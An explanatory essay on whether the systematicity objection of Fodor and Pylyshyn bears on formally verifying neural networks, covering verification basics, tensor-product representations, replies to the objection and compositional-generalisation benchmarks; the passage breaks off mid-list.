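# Does the systematicity objection to neural networks bear on verifying them?

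## What are systematicity and verification?

In cognitive science, a system has systematicity if its ability to represent or process one item comes with the ability to do the same for structurally related items. For example, anyone who understands the sentence "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". In computer science, verification means proving that a system meets a precisely stated requirement on every input in some set, rather than testing only some of those inputs. Both terms are applied to neural networks, the kind of program on which most current AI is based. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn objected that nothing in the design of a neural network guarantees systematicity, and that such networks therefore cannot explain why human thought has it. Separately, engineers who want to put neural networks into cars and aircraft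 would like proof that the networks will behave as required.

### Networks, weights and training

A neural network, called a connectionist network in older writing, consists of simple connected units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry explains that each unit has a number, called its activation, and that all units compute their activations in much the same way. A unit multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. A very common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), changes negative sums to 0 and leaves other sums unchanged.

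Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives an example about as small as a network can get. One number x comes in, a unit computes 2x + 1, and the next unit applies the ReLU. The whole network is then the function

f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1).

Training would set the 2 and the 1. Strictly, the 2 is a weight and the 1 is a "bias", but people usually call both weights or parameters. Large networks do the same sort of arithmetic with billions of such numbers.

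Training starts from random weights. In the usual procedure, an algorithm feeds the network an example, compares the output with the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to bring the two closer. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody sets the final weights by hand or has to decide what any of them stands for. The weights usually stay fixed after training, and the network is then a definite mathematical function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers.

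The mathematician Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, points out that people use "neural network" both for a family of functions, one for each possible setting of the weights, and for a single member of the family with its weights fixed. Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection is about the family, since they ask what follows from being a network at all, whereas a verification proof is about one member.

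A transformer is a type of neural network that processes sequences, and it is the type used in today's language models. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which may be a whole word or a fragment. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report that GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each of which updates them. The distinctive step in each block is self-attention, which computes how much each token should draw on the others, so that the vector for "it" can take in information from the noun to which "it" refers. The network computes its probabilities from the final vectors. After "The cat is on the", for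 instance, "mat" should get a high probability. To write a longer text, a program picks a token, appends it and runs the network again.

The right answer for each prediction is the next token in the training text, so nobody has to supply it separately. Developers then use further training, called post-training, to turn a raw predictor of text into something useful.

Millière and Buckner describe an earlier way of representing a sentence by averaging the vectors of its words. Averaging loses word order, so "a law book" and "a book law" come out identical, as would "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". A transformer has the means to tell such sentences apart, but that doesn't settle whether a transformer that handles one of them well will also handle the other well.

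### What it is to operate on structured symbols

Most ordinary software, and most AI before the current wave, works differently. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, describe a toy machine that writes expressions on a tape. Its only rule is to write P whenever an expression of the form P&Q ("P and Q") appears on the tape. Given "A&B", it writes "A". Given "(AvBvC)&(DvEvF)", where "v" means "or", it writes "(AvBvC)".

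The rule applies to any expression with an ampersand in the right place, whatever P and Q stand for, even if no one has ever put that expression on the tape. This is possible because the expression "A&B" literally contains the expression "A", which the machine can find and copy out. A representation that contains its parts in this way has constituent structure. A system that computes by operating on structured expressions according to their form has a classical, or symbolic, architecture. In this literature, "symbol" usually means an item that can be part of such expressions.

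For comparison, they draw a deliberately crude network with one node labeled "A&B" and another labeled "A", connected so that exciting the first excites the second. This network also gets from "A and B" to "A", but the "A&B" node has no parts corresponding to the parts of its label. Changing the labels doesn't affect how the network runs, whereas changing the symbols on the tape changes what the classical machine does. An inference from "C and D" to "C" would need its own nodes and connection, and the first connection doesn't ensure that the second exists.

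Real networks are far richer than this drawing, and how much of the contrast survives in them is a matter of dispute.

### One pair of sentences

Fodor and Pylyshyn introduce systematicity by comparing two ways of knowing a language. Someone who learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because one can learn any entry in a phrase book without learning the rest. By contrast, a native speaker who can say that John loves the girl can always say that the girl loves John.

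The claim is about grammar, not vocabulary. People learn words more or less one at a time, so someone may well know "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer".

Constituent structure would account for the pattern. If "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, and a noun phrase followed by a transitive verb such as "loves" and another noun phrase makes a sentence, then anyone who has mastered this much can understand "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl". If each sentence were a single unanalysed item, understanding one would give no reason to expect understanding of another. Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that the same is true of thought, even in creatures that don't speak. Writing aRb for "a stands in relation R to b", they bet that few animals can represent aRb but not bRa. Such an animal could learn to pick the picture in which the square is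 larger than the triangle, but no amount of training would get it to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. They call a mind with such isolated abilities "punctate".

"Systematic" can describe what a system does or how it does it, and the difference will matter for proofs. Behavioural systematicity is systematicity in the outputs, however the system produces them. Representational systematicity comes from representations built of shared, reusable parts. A phrase book that happened to list both sentences about John and the girl would be behaviourally systematic for that pair, even though nothing in it connects the two entries.

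### A claim about every input

Verification, in its simplest form, concerns a function f, a set X of inputs and a property P that the outputs should have. The claim to prove is:

for every x in X, P(f(x)) holds.

For example, suppose the network is f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), X is the set of all numbers from 0 to 1, and the property is that the output never exceeds 3. For any x in X, 2x + 1 is between 1 and 3. Since this value is positive, the ReLU outputs it unchanged, so the output is at most 3. This proves the property for all of the infinitely many inputs in X.

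If the requirement is tightened to 2.9, a tester who tries 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 gets 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, all within the limit. But the requirement is false, since an input of 0.98 gives 2.96. An input in the set that breaks the property is called a counterexample. Testing means running the system on some inputs and checking the outputs. It can find counterexamples, but even if every test passes, it doesn't show what happens on the inputs that no one tried. Dijkstra (1970) made this point about programs in general in *Notes on Structured Programming*, though his claim that tests reveal bugs but never establish that there are none is slightly too strong. If a function has only finitely many possible inputs, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* observes, one can try them all, and the testing then amounts to a proof.

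A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do and on which inputs. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines it as a pair of conditions, one on the input and one on the output, which other writers call the precondition and postcondition. Albarghouthi's textbook gives the example of a network that steers an aircraft away from other traffic. The network scores each possible manoeuvre, and the aircraft carries out the one with the lowest score. One specification is roughly that if another aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and slow, and one's own aircraft is fast, then the score for doing nothing must be below 1,500. Its purpose is to keep the system from overreacting to distant traffic.

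This requirement is much weaker than "avoid collisions", as is typical. A factorial program has a mathematically defined right answer for each input, so one can try to prove the program fully correct. Albarghouthi notes that nobody has a mathematical definition of an image that shows a cat, and that people train networks for such tasks because they lack one. They can write down only partial requirements. He thinks that finding good requirements is harder than proving them. The requirements he considers also constrain only inputs and outputs, not how the network gets from one to the other.

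The partial requirement that researchers study most is local robustness, which means that the network's answer must not change when someone changes a given input by at most a stated amount. If x₀ is the given input and ε the amount, the set X contains every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, where the bars stand for some measure of distance, and f must put every x in X in the same class as x₀. Albarghouthi's example is a scanned handwritten 7 of 28 by 28 pixels, each a shade between 0 and 1. The network must give the same label to the original and to every image whose pixels each differ from the original's by at most 0.1.

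There are too many permitted images to test them all. If a computer stores each pixel as one of 256 shades, every pixel has at least 26 permitted values, and the number of permitted images has more than 1,100 digits. A successful proof would cover only small changes to that one 7, not a 7 in someone else's handwriting. With the property defined this way, the proof would also not show that the label is right. A network that labels this 7 and every permitted variation of it as a 1 is locally robust there.

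### Sound and complete

A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. It takes a network and a specification and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the two standard measures of a verifier's quality. A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true property of the kind it handles. For the small network above, a verifier that returned "true" for the limit of 2.9 would be unsound, and one that returned "unknown" for the limit of 3 would be incomplete.

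Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve without the other. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, because it never proves anything false, but it is useless. A program that searches for counterexamples and returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete, as Szász and colleagues remark, because a true property has no counterexamples. But this is only testing, and an empty search doesn't prove that the property is true. People in the field treat unsoundness as much worse than incompleteness. In their 2026 annual competition, a correct verdict earned 10 points, "unknown" earned none, and a wrong verdict lost 150 points (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

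A verifier's proof applies first to an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers. Computers round, so the proof may not hold for the network as it runs. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks that behave differently on a particular machine than in exact arithmetic, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them.

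### Networks and symbols together

A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with an explicit symbolic component, such as a set of rules, a program or a logical reasoner. The network learns from data and handles messy input, while the symbolic component stores or manipulates expressions whose form and rules its designers can state.

Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, define neurosymbolic AI broadly, including language models that write code and run it in an interpreter. Their clearest example of a system that offers guarantees is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for mathematics. A network proposes steps of a proof, and Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, accepts or rejects them.

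This leaves two questions about guarantees. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked a different question, about what could explain a fact about minds. Someone could agree with them entirely about minds and still answer either question about guarantees either way.

The first question is whether the absence of explicit symbols makes guarantees harder to obtain. Chiatti and colleagues call requirements on deep networks "notoriously difficult to check". But a network without explicit symbols may also have millions of weights and a task that no one can define, and the difficulty might come from those instead.

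The second question is whether adding symbols helps. A symbolic layer can check a network's outputs against a formal specification, or block those that violate it. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) see this as an opportunity, but say the guarantee covers what the user wanted only if the specification captures it and the symbols have the same meaning in the system as in the specification. If a driving system's symbol for "red light" is also active for pedestrians, a proof that uses this symbol is not only about red lights.

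## What was the objection, and how was it answered?

In 1988 connectionism was fashionable, and some of its advocates proposed replacing the classical theory that thinking consists of operations on symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against that proposal. They accepted that the brain is a network of neurons, and they agreed with the connectionists that minds have internal states that represent things. The two sides disagreed about how those states relate to one another. As Fodor and Pylyshyn read connectionist theory, the only basic relation is causal, with activity in one node raising or lowering activity in another. Classical theory adds constituent structure, so that the thought that John loves the girl contains something that stands for John.

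### Why thoughts should have parts

The argument from systematicity runs as follows.

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and the same goes for thoughts in general.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. If the two thoughts consist of the same parts, and the same rules put the parts together, then the ability to have one thought brings the other with it.
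4. Nothing about being a connectionist network ties the two abilities together.
5. So the mind, at the level at which it represents things, is not a connectionist network.

This is an inference to the best explanation. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that no rival explanation seems to be available, and a critic could reply by producing one. They extend the argument from language to thought by assuming that understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, so anyone who understands both sentences can think both thoughts.

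An older argument starts from productivity, the premise that a person can in principle understand indefinitely many sentences. It concludes that a finite brain could do this only by building its representations from a limited stock of reusable parts. But nobody has understood more than finitely many sentences, and people fail on some short ones, such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", an example from the connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that the trouble lies in this one kind of nesting, since everyone follows the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, in which each new clause describes the last thing mentioned. People also do better with more time or pencil and paper, which suggests that the limit comes from memory and attention, not knowledge of the language.

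They think networks offer no good way to distinguish knowledge from memory. Lengthening the tape of a Turing machine (an idealised computer that writes symbols on a tape) gives it more memory without changing its program. Adding units to a network, however, changes which nodes connect to which, and so makes it a different machine.

Still, a connectionist can refuse to treat people's abilities as infinite, even as an idealisation, and Rumelhart and McClelland did. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore set productivity aside and rest their case on systematicity, which needs only an observation about what people can actually do, even if their abilities are limited. A phrase book is a bad model of a speaker because its entries are independent of one another, not because it is finite. A creature with only four sentences would raise the same question if every member of its species had exactly those four.

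Shared parts connect two thoughts only if they mean the same thing in both. Knowing "kicked" and "bucket", for example, is little help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket" when it means that the man died. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore add a principle of compositionality, that to the extent that a language is systematic, a word makes about the same contribution to every expression that contains it. The principle also explains many entailments, such as that a brown cow is brown and is a cow. This would not follow if "brown" meant one thing before a noun and something else after "is".

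Some connectionists doubted that meanings are this stable. They expected a network to represent coffee differently in "can with coffee", "tree with coffee" and "man with coffee", with only a family resemblance between the representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that if turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference is valid because "slower than" expresses the same relation throughout. If it expressed only similar relations, someone would have to say what kind of similarity keeps the inference valid. It wouldn't be enough for all the relations to be transitive, because "furrier than" is transitive too, and you can't infer anything about speed from a premise about fur.

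Fodor and Pylyshyn's last argument is about inference. People who can conclude P from "P and Q and R" can also conclude it from "P and Q". In a classical system, a single operation, which copies out one of the conjuncts, draws both inferences. A network could just as easily have gaps that real minds don't have. It could draw the first inference but not the second. It could draw such inferences only from premises with an odd number of conjuncts or, to use their example, only from premises acquired on a Tuesday.

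They trace all of this to a single source. Classical theories treat the mind's representations as a set generated by rules, and rules that generate one item normally generate related items too. Connectionist theories treat the representations as a list, which can contain any collection of items.

### A concession and a dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can be systematic, since one could choose to build only networks that have a node for bRa whenever they have one for aRb. Exhibiting a network that handles both sentences about John and the girl therefore does not refute them. They object that the same architecture equally permits a network with one node and not the other. To explain why minds are never like that, a connectionist would need to name a mechanism that produces systematic networks and prevents unsystematic ones. Fodor and Pylyshyn know of only one such mechanism,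 a classical architecture.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, use a thought experiment to distinguish having a pattern from explaining it. They imagine minds whose language has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. The most efficient way to store this language is probably a table with four entries. A mind with that table is behaviourally systematic, since it has all four sentences. But if every mind of this kind has all four, the table doesn't explain why, because a table with one entry more or one fewer would be equally good. Analysing the sentences into two terms and a relation does explain it, even if the mind actually stores them as a table.

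The analysis and the table are at different levels, and Fodor and Pylyshyn are happy for connectionism to be true at the lower one, as a theory of implementation, meaning the machinery on which a symbol system runs. They point out that a VAX, a common computer of the time, is also a network in which excitation passes between elements with thresholds, yet at the level at which it processes representations it is an ordinary symbol-manipulating computer. In their view, modeling symbol processing with units and weights no more provides a new theory of the mind than modeling rocks as collections of molecules provides a new theory of geology. They also leave open the possibility that networks carry out those mental processes that really are statistical inference, though they doubt that there are many.

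Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin later restated this as a dilemma in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991). They argued that a connectionist who can't account for systematicity has no adequate basis for a theory of cognition, while one who accounts for it through processes sensitive to constituent structure has at best described an implementation of a classical system.

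People replied in several incompatible ways. Some denied that there was anything to explain. In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) reports that some critics held that thought is not systematic and others claimed not to understand what that would mean, and he defends the systematicity of thought against both. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, object instead that connectionism never gave up structured representations, and cite numerous attempts to put them into networks. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky made the most fully worked out of these attempts.

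### Smolensky's tensor products

Fodor and Pylyshyn had already considered one way for a network to represent who does what to whom. The network has a unit for John as agent (the one who acts), a unit for Mary as patient (the one acted on), a unit for loving, and so on, and it represents "John loves Mary" by switching on the right units. The scheme fails on "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", because "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" switches on the same six units. A separate unit for each whole situation, such as John's loving Mary, would avoid this, but the network would then need about as many units as the language has sentences. (They cite an estimate that there are about as many well-formed twenty-word English sentences as seconds since the universe began.) Under the first scheme, the units for John as agent and John as patient also have nothing in common except the labels people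 give them, so a network could have one without the other.

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, uses the same division into roles and their fillers, but represents each role and filler as a vector. He binds a filler to a role by taking their tensor product, written ⊗, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. A filler with n numbers and a role with m numbers give a binding with n × m numbers, one for each "binding unit" in the network. He represents a whole structure as the sum of its bindings.

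The smallest example needs only four vectors:

John = (1, 0), Mary = (0, 1)

agent = (1, 0), patient = (0, 1)

If the filler's numbers go down the side and the role's numbers along the top, each binding is a grid of two rows and two columns. Written with a semicolon between the rows,

John ⊗ agent = [1 0; 0 0]

Mary ⊗ patient = [0 0; 0 1]

and the sum of the two represents John as the lover and Mary as the beloved:

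John loves Mary = [1 0; 0 1].

For the other sentence the bindings are Mary ⊗ agent = [0 0; 1 0] and John ⊗ patient = [0 1; 0 0], so

Mary loves John = [0 1; 1 0].

(The verb would also have its own vector and role, but these are the same in both sentences, so they don't affect the comparison.) If the network had just added the vectors for John and Mary, it would have got (1, 1) for both sentences.

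The network can also recover a filler from its role. It finds the agent by multiplying the numbers in each row by the corresponding numbers of the agent vector and adding them up. For "John loves Mary", the top row gives 1×1 + 0×0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0×1 + 1×0 = 0, so the result is (1, 0), which is John. For "Mary loves John", the same steps give (0, 1), which is Mary. Using the patient vector instead gives the other person in each case.

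In this example every vector has a single 1, so each binding unit stands for one combination, such as John as agent. That looks very like the scheme that Fodor and Pylyshyn had dismissed, and Smolensky treats it as the most local special case of his method. The case that interests him is the distributed one, in which every unit takes part in representing everything. Suppose instead that

John = (1, 2), Mary = (3, 1)

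agent = (1, 1), patient = (1, −1).

Then

John loves Mary = [1 1; 2 2] + [3 −3; 1 −1] = [4 −2; 3 1]

Mary loves John = [3 3; 1 1] + [1 −1; 2 −2] = [4 2; 3 −1].

No number in either grid stands for John, the agent, or John as agent, but the grids still contain that information. Multiplying the rows of the first grid by the agent vector gives 4 − 2 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4, and (2, 4) is John's vector doubled. Doing the same with the second grid gives (6, 2), which is Mary's vector doubled. John as agent and John as patient now share more than a label, because both are built from the same vector (1, 2).

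The recovered filler was correct, apart from the doubling, because the two role vectors are at right angles. Smolensky proves that if the role vectors overlap, the simple method returns the right filler mixed with some of the wrong ones, in proportion to the overlap. For example, if patient is changed to (0.6, 0.8) in the first set of vectors, asking for the agent of "John loves Mary" returns (1, 0.6), which is John plus 0.6 of Mary. As long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, each role has a corrected vector that removes the wrong fillers completely. Here the corrected vector for the agent is (1, −0.75), and it returns exactly (1, 0).

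Addition also causes a problem when a network has to represent two sentences at once. With the first set of vectors, "John loves Mary" plus "Mary loves John" is [1 1; 1 1]. "John loves John" plus "Mary loves Mary" has the same sum, so the network can't distinguish two people who love each other from two people who each love themselves. This is another form of the problem about Bill and Sally, and Smolensky himself describes it for pairs of letters. One remedy within his method is to treat a whole sentence as a filler and bind it to a further role, such as "first of two sentences". But the number of units then multiplies with each level of nesting. With vectors of two numbers, a sentence takes four units and a pair of sentences takes eight.

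Fodor and Pylyshyn had foreseen this kind of answer. They wrote that if connectionists let their features combine according to a syntax, that would be "just to give up the game", because the features would then have the structure of classical symbols. Smolensky doesn't accept this. He thinks networks that merely implemented symbol systems might be faster and might tolerate hardware faults better, but would be as brittle as the symbolic AI of the day. He wants to keep the symbolic description of what a network represents but replace the step-by-step application of rules with many soft constraints acting at once on the numbers in the grid.

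### Fodor and McLaughlin's rejoinder

The reply was that tensor products show only that a network can represent structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor and McLaughlin point out that one can train a network to recognise "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". If a network does turn out to be systematic, they regard that as a lucky accident.

The small example shows how the gap could arise. If the unit for Mary as agent is removed from the network with the simple vectors, "John loves Mary" is still fully represented, because it needs only the units for John as agent and Mary as patient. The representation of "Mary loves John" loses its agent. The result is still an ordinary network, with three binding units instead of four. This kind of gap is harder to produce with the distributed vectors, because both sentences use all four units and removing any one of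 them damages both. But the definition of a tensor product still allows the rest of the network to have weights that make use of [4 −2; 3 1] and ignore [4 2; 3 −1].

To explain systematicity, then, a theory must make it follow as a matter of natural law, or what philosophers call nomic necessity. Fodor and McLaughlin used this requirement against Smolensky's system, but the cognitive scientist Hadley writes that if their analysis is right, it is doubtful whether any existing connectionist system would do better.

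The other half of the dilemma applies if later stages of the network do use the agent vector to determine who loves whom. Those stages are then sensitive to constituent structure in some sense, and Fodor and McLaughlin would count the whole network as an implementation of a classical system. Whether they would be justified depends on whether the grid [4 −2; 3 1] has constituents in the way that a written sentence does.

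### Structure without literal parts

In 1990 the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed a test that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many others adopted. A representation is sentence-like if producing it also produces its constituents. For example, anyone who writes "John loves Mary" also writes "John". The grid [4 −2; 3 1] fails this test because John's vector (1, 2) is neither a row nor a column of it, and appears only when someone carries out the multiplication. If a network can process such representations correctly without unpacking them first, it uses structure without being a classical system, which would avoid both halves of the dilemma.

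The philosopher David Chalmers argued that this way is open. In *Connectionism and compositionality*, Chalmers (1993) first shows that the original argument must contain some flaw. Fodor and Pylyshyn reason about networks in which a single node represents each concept, then say that using a pattern over many nodes instead makes no relevant difference. Since every network represents things in one of these two ways, their reasoning, if sound, covers all networks, including those that implement a Turing machine. But everyone agrees that those networks can handle both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", so the argument proves too much. Fodor and Pylyshyn make an exception for implementations in their conclusion, but no step in their reasoning includes that exception. Chalmers compares this to a scientist who proves from general principles that no planet can support life and, when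 someone mentions Earth, says that she meant every planet except Earth.

On one reading, the premise itself makes the exception for implementations. It says that no system can combine meanings properly unless its representations have classical constituents, which implementations have. Chalmers replies that this premise assumes what is in dispute, and that the 1988 paper gives it little support. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* argues that the 1988 argument fails, but that its conclusion survives the networks proposed as counterexamples and a better argument for it may be available.

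Chalmers argues that the objection goes wrong when it extends a point about single nodes to patterns. If one fixed node always represents John, the only way to combine John with other concepts is to switch on several nodes together, which makes "John loves the girl" no different from "the girl loves John". A computer can put the same symbol in different memory locations, depending on what it combines with. Distributed representations can also vary. In Smolensky's scheme, the pattern for John as agent differs from the pattern for John as patient, and this difference encodes the structure. Chalmers adds experimental results in which networks operate directly on distributed representations in ways that depend on their structure. He presents these operations as quite unlike the classical procedure of finding a part and copying it.

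This is a good answer to the charge that networks have no structure to work with, but it doesn't meet the demand for an explanation, as Chalmers more or less says. He writes that movable representation "merely allows compositional semantics; it does not guarantee it". Standard early networks didn't exploit the possibility, and turning it into systematic processing took "complex design work". Fodor and McLaughlin could accept all of this, because designers who work hard to make a network systematic show only that the architecture permits systematicity, which nobody had denied in 1988.

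### Symbol systems can have gaps too

Another reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, among others, is that classical architectures don't make systematicity necessary either. A classical architecture can have rules that cover both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", or rules that cover only one of them. Whether a symbolic program that recognises the first sentence also recognises the second therefore depends on the rules its programmer gave it. If a network's systematicity is an accident because some other network lacks it, then a symbol system's systematicity is an accident for the same reason.

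Goodale and Mascarenhas, who defend the original challenge, supply a grammar that shows this. Let I(x, y, z) mean that x introduced y to z, and let there be three terms, a, b and c, for Ann, Bill and Claire. The natural rule is:

if x, y and z are any of the terms a, b, c, then I(x, y, z) is well formed.

It yields 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 expressions, and whoever can represent that Ann introduced Bill to Claire can represent that Bill introduced Ann to Claire. Now split the terms into two classes, one with only a in it and the other with b and c, and change the rule:

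if x is a, and y and z are each b or c, then I(x, y, z) is well formed.

This yields 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 expressions, including I(a, b, c) but not I(b, a, c). The system is as classical as the first one, because its expressions have constituents and its rule applies to them according to their form. Yet it is the kind of punctate mind that was supposed to be impossible.

Fodor and Pylyshyn sometimes write as if this couldn't happen. They say that for a classicist, the architecture guarantees the connection between related thoughts. They also cite evidence from the psychologist Steven Pinker that children never go through a stage of giving noun phrases a different internal structure depending on whether they are subjects or objects. This is evidence that human grammars are unlike the contrived one, but it doesn't show that they are unlike it because they are symbol systems. That conclusion requires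 the further assumption that the grammar puts all its names in a single class, which the architecture doesn't guarantee.

Goodale and Mascarenhas report that the cognitive scientists Steven Phillips and William Wilson proposed in 2014 to close this gap by strengthening the symbolic theory with category theory, a branch of mathematics that characterises things by the maps between them. Phillips and Wilson wanted to identify exactly those symbolic theories that have to be systematic.

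A standard notion from category theory gives some idea of how a definition could do this. Mathematicians often define a construction by a universal property, a condition that only one result can satisfy, apart from relabelling. For ordered pairs, the condition implies that there is exactly one pair for every choice of first and second term. A collection that includes (a, b) but not (b, a) doesn't satisfy the condition, so it isn't the collection of pairs. If a theory says that the mind's representations of relations form such a construction, it doesn't have to rule out the gap separately.

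This condition alone doesn't exclude the contrived grammar, because its four expressions also form a complete set of triples, with the first term taken from the class containing a and the other two from the class containing b and c. To exclude it, the theory must also require all three terms to come from the same class. This requirement is natural, but it too goes beyond the use of symbols. If theorists may add requirements to symbol systems until only systematic ones are left, they can hardly object when connectionists do the same for networks.

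### What an architecture gives by default

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the objection can't require networks to produce systematicity with nomic necessity, because classical architectures don't do that either. The objection therefore needs a weaker standard that classical architectures meet and networks don't, and according to the encyclopedia, nobody has yet made a convincing case for one.

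Goodale and Mascarenhas propose judging an architecture by what it provides by default. The contrived grammar is possible, but its definition is strictly more complicated than the natural one, because someone has to divide the terms into classes for no evident reason. A gap therefore takes extra work in a symbol system, whereas in a network, they say, systematicity does, because nothing about the architecture requires a network to represent Ann, Bill and introducing as such in order to represent that Ann introduced Bill to Claire. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already included this standard in their 1988 text, next to the stronger claims. They wrote that a theory with structured representations would have to "go out of its way" to allow for a person who understands one of the John sentences and not the other, and that gaps are the normal case for a theory without such representations.

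In this form, the claim has found some acceptance among connectionists. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that Smolensky rejected the bleak conclusion about connectionism but agreed that systematicity follows almost automatically from using symbols and takes considerable ingenuity to get from a network. His tensor products were his way of getting it. *On being systematically connectionist*, however, observed in 1994 that no major defender of the classical view had conceded in print that connectionists had a non-classical explanation of systematicity.

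"By default" is looser than necessity, and it is easier to apply to grammars than to networks. When two grammars use the same notation, one can see which needs the extra clause. A network's abilities depend on its weights, which depend on the training data and method as well as the wiring. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not expect training to help. They thought networks learn by modelling the statistics of experience, so a network would come to infer A from "A and B" because the two had gone together in its examples, not because of the expression's form. But this was a prediction about what training produces, and testing it requires trained networks.

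Connectionists accordingly began to set themselves graded tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hadley's scale, on which the weakest grade requires a network to recognise new sequences of familiar words. Strong systematicity requires it to recognise "Mary loves John" even if "Mary" was never a subject in any training sentence, and an even stronger grade also requires it to get the meaning right. All of these grades concern what a network does with new sentences. A high score would weaken the prediction about training, but it would not by itself show why the network did well, and Goodale and Mascarenhas insist that the dispute of the 1980s was about that explanation.

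The objection therefore survives only as a comparison between two families of systems. If we know only that a system can represent aRb and has a classical architecture, we have a reason, though not proof, to expect that it can represent bRa, whereas we have no such reason if we know only that it can represent aRb and is a network. Someone examining a particular system knows more about it than this. A network with given weights may represent both, and a symbolic program with rules like those for Ann, Bill and Claire will represent only one.

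## Do today's networks handle new combinations of familiar parts?

Today's networks often handle new combinations of familiar parts, but a network can do well on one set of combinations and badly on another that looks no harder. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected learning from examples to leave gaps of this kind. Researchers check for them by training a network on some combinations and testing it on others. Much of the disagreement about the results is over which combinations count as new.

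### Holding out combinations

In a test of compositional generalisation, the parts and the rules for combining them are the same in training and testing, but no combination occurs in both. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which a network translates commands into actions. The training set contains "jump twice after run", with the answer RUN JUMP JUMP, and "run and turn left", with the answer RUN LTURN. The test command is "jump twice and turn left". Its words and the rule for "and" are familiar from training, so a network that has learned them should answer JUMP JUMP LTURN.

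How hard such a test is depends on what the training set leaves out. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), Vegner, de Souza and colleagues sort existing tests by Hadley's 1994 scale. A network has weak systematicity if, after training on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", it can handle "Mary loves John". Mary has already appeared as a subject and John as an object, so only the pairing is new. Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences that contain other clauses, again with every word in a position it has held before. Only strong systematicity, which Hadley thought was closest to what people do, requires a network to handle words in positions they never held in training.

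The jumping commands follow the style of SCAN, a 2018 benchmark with 20,910 commands built from 13 words. In its best-known version, the training set shows "jump" only on its own, but shows other verbs in all sorts of commands. The test then uses "jump" in those sorts of commands. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) report that an ordinary transformer made no errors when the test commands were chosen at random, but got 99.27% of the new uses of "jump" wrong. This is roughly what Fodor and Pylyshyn would have predicted.

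COGS (2020) applies the idea to English sentences, which a network must translate into logical formulas. Most of its tests put a familiar word in a new role, and a standard transformer got only about 6% of those wrong. The other tests use new sentence structures, such as deeper nesting, or a phrase like "the cake on the table" as a subject when such phrases were only objects in training. Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that standard transformers fail almost completely on these structural tests.

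Scores on both benchmarks can misrepresent how systematic a network is. When other researchers removed irrelevant symbols from the COGS formulas and made similar changes that preserved the meanings, the same kinds of network did much better on new structures, so the notation caused part of the failure. Vegner and colleagues cite an argument that a network can score well on SCAN through a few simple modelling tricks, without systematicity.

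### Practice at learning languages

Lake and Baroni, who had also made SCAN, thought that a network might need practice at combining things, much as people need practice at mathematics. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains the network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning a new one from a few examples.

The main task uses invented words that stand for rows of coloured circles. "Dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue. Three other words work as functions.

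- "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red.
- "Blicket" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
- "Kiki" swaps whatever stands on its two sides, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

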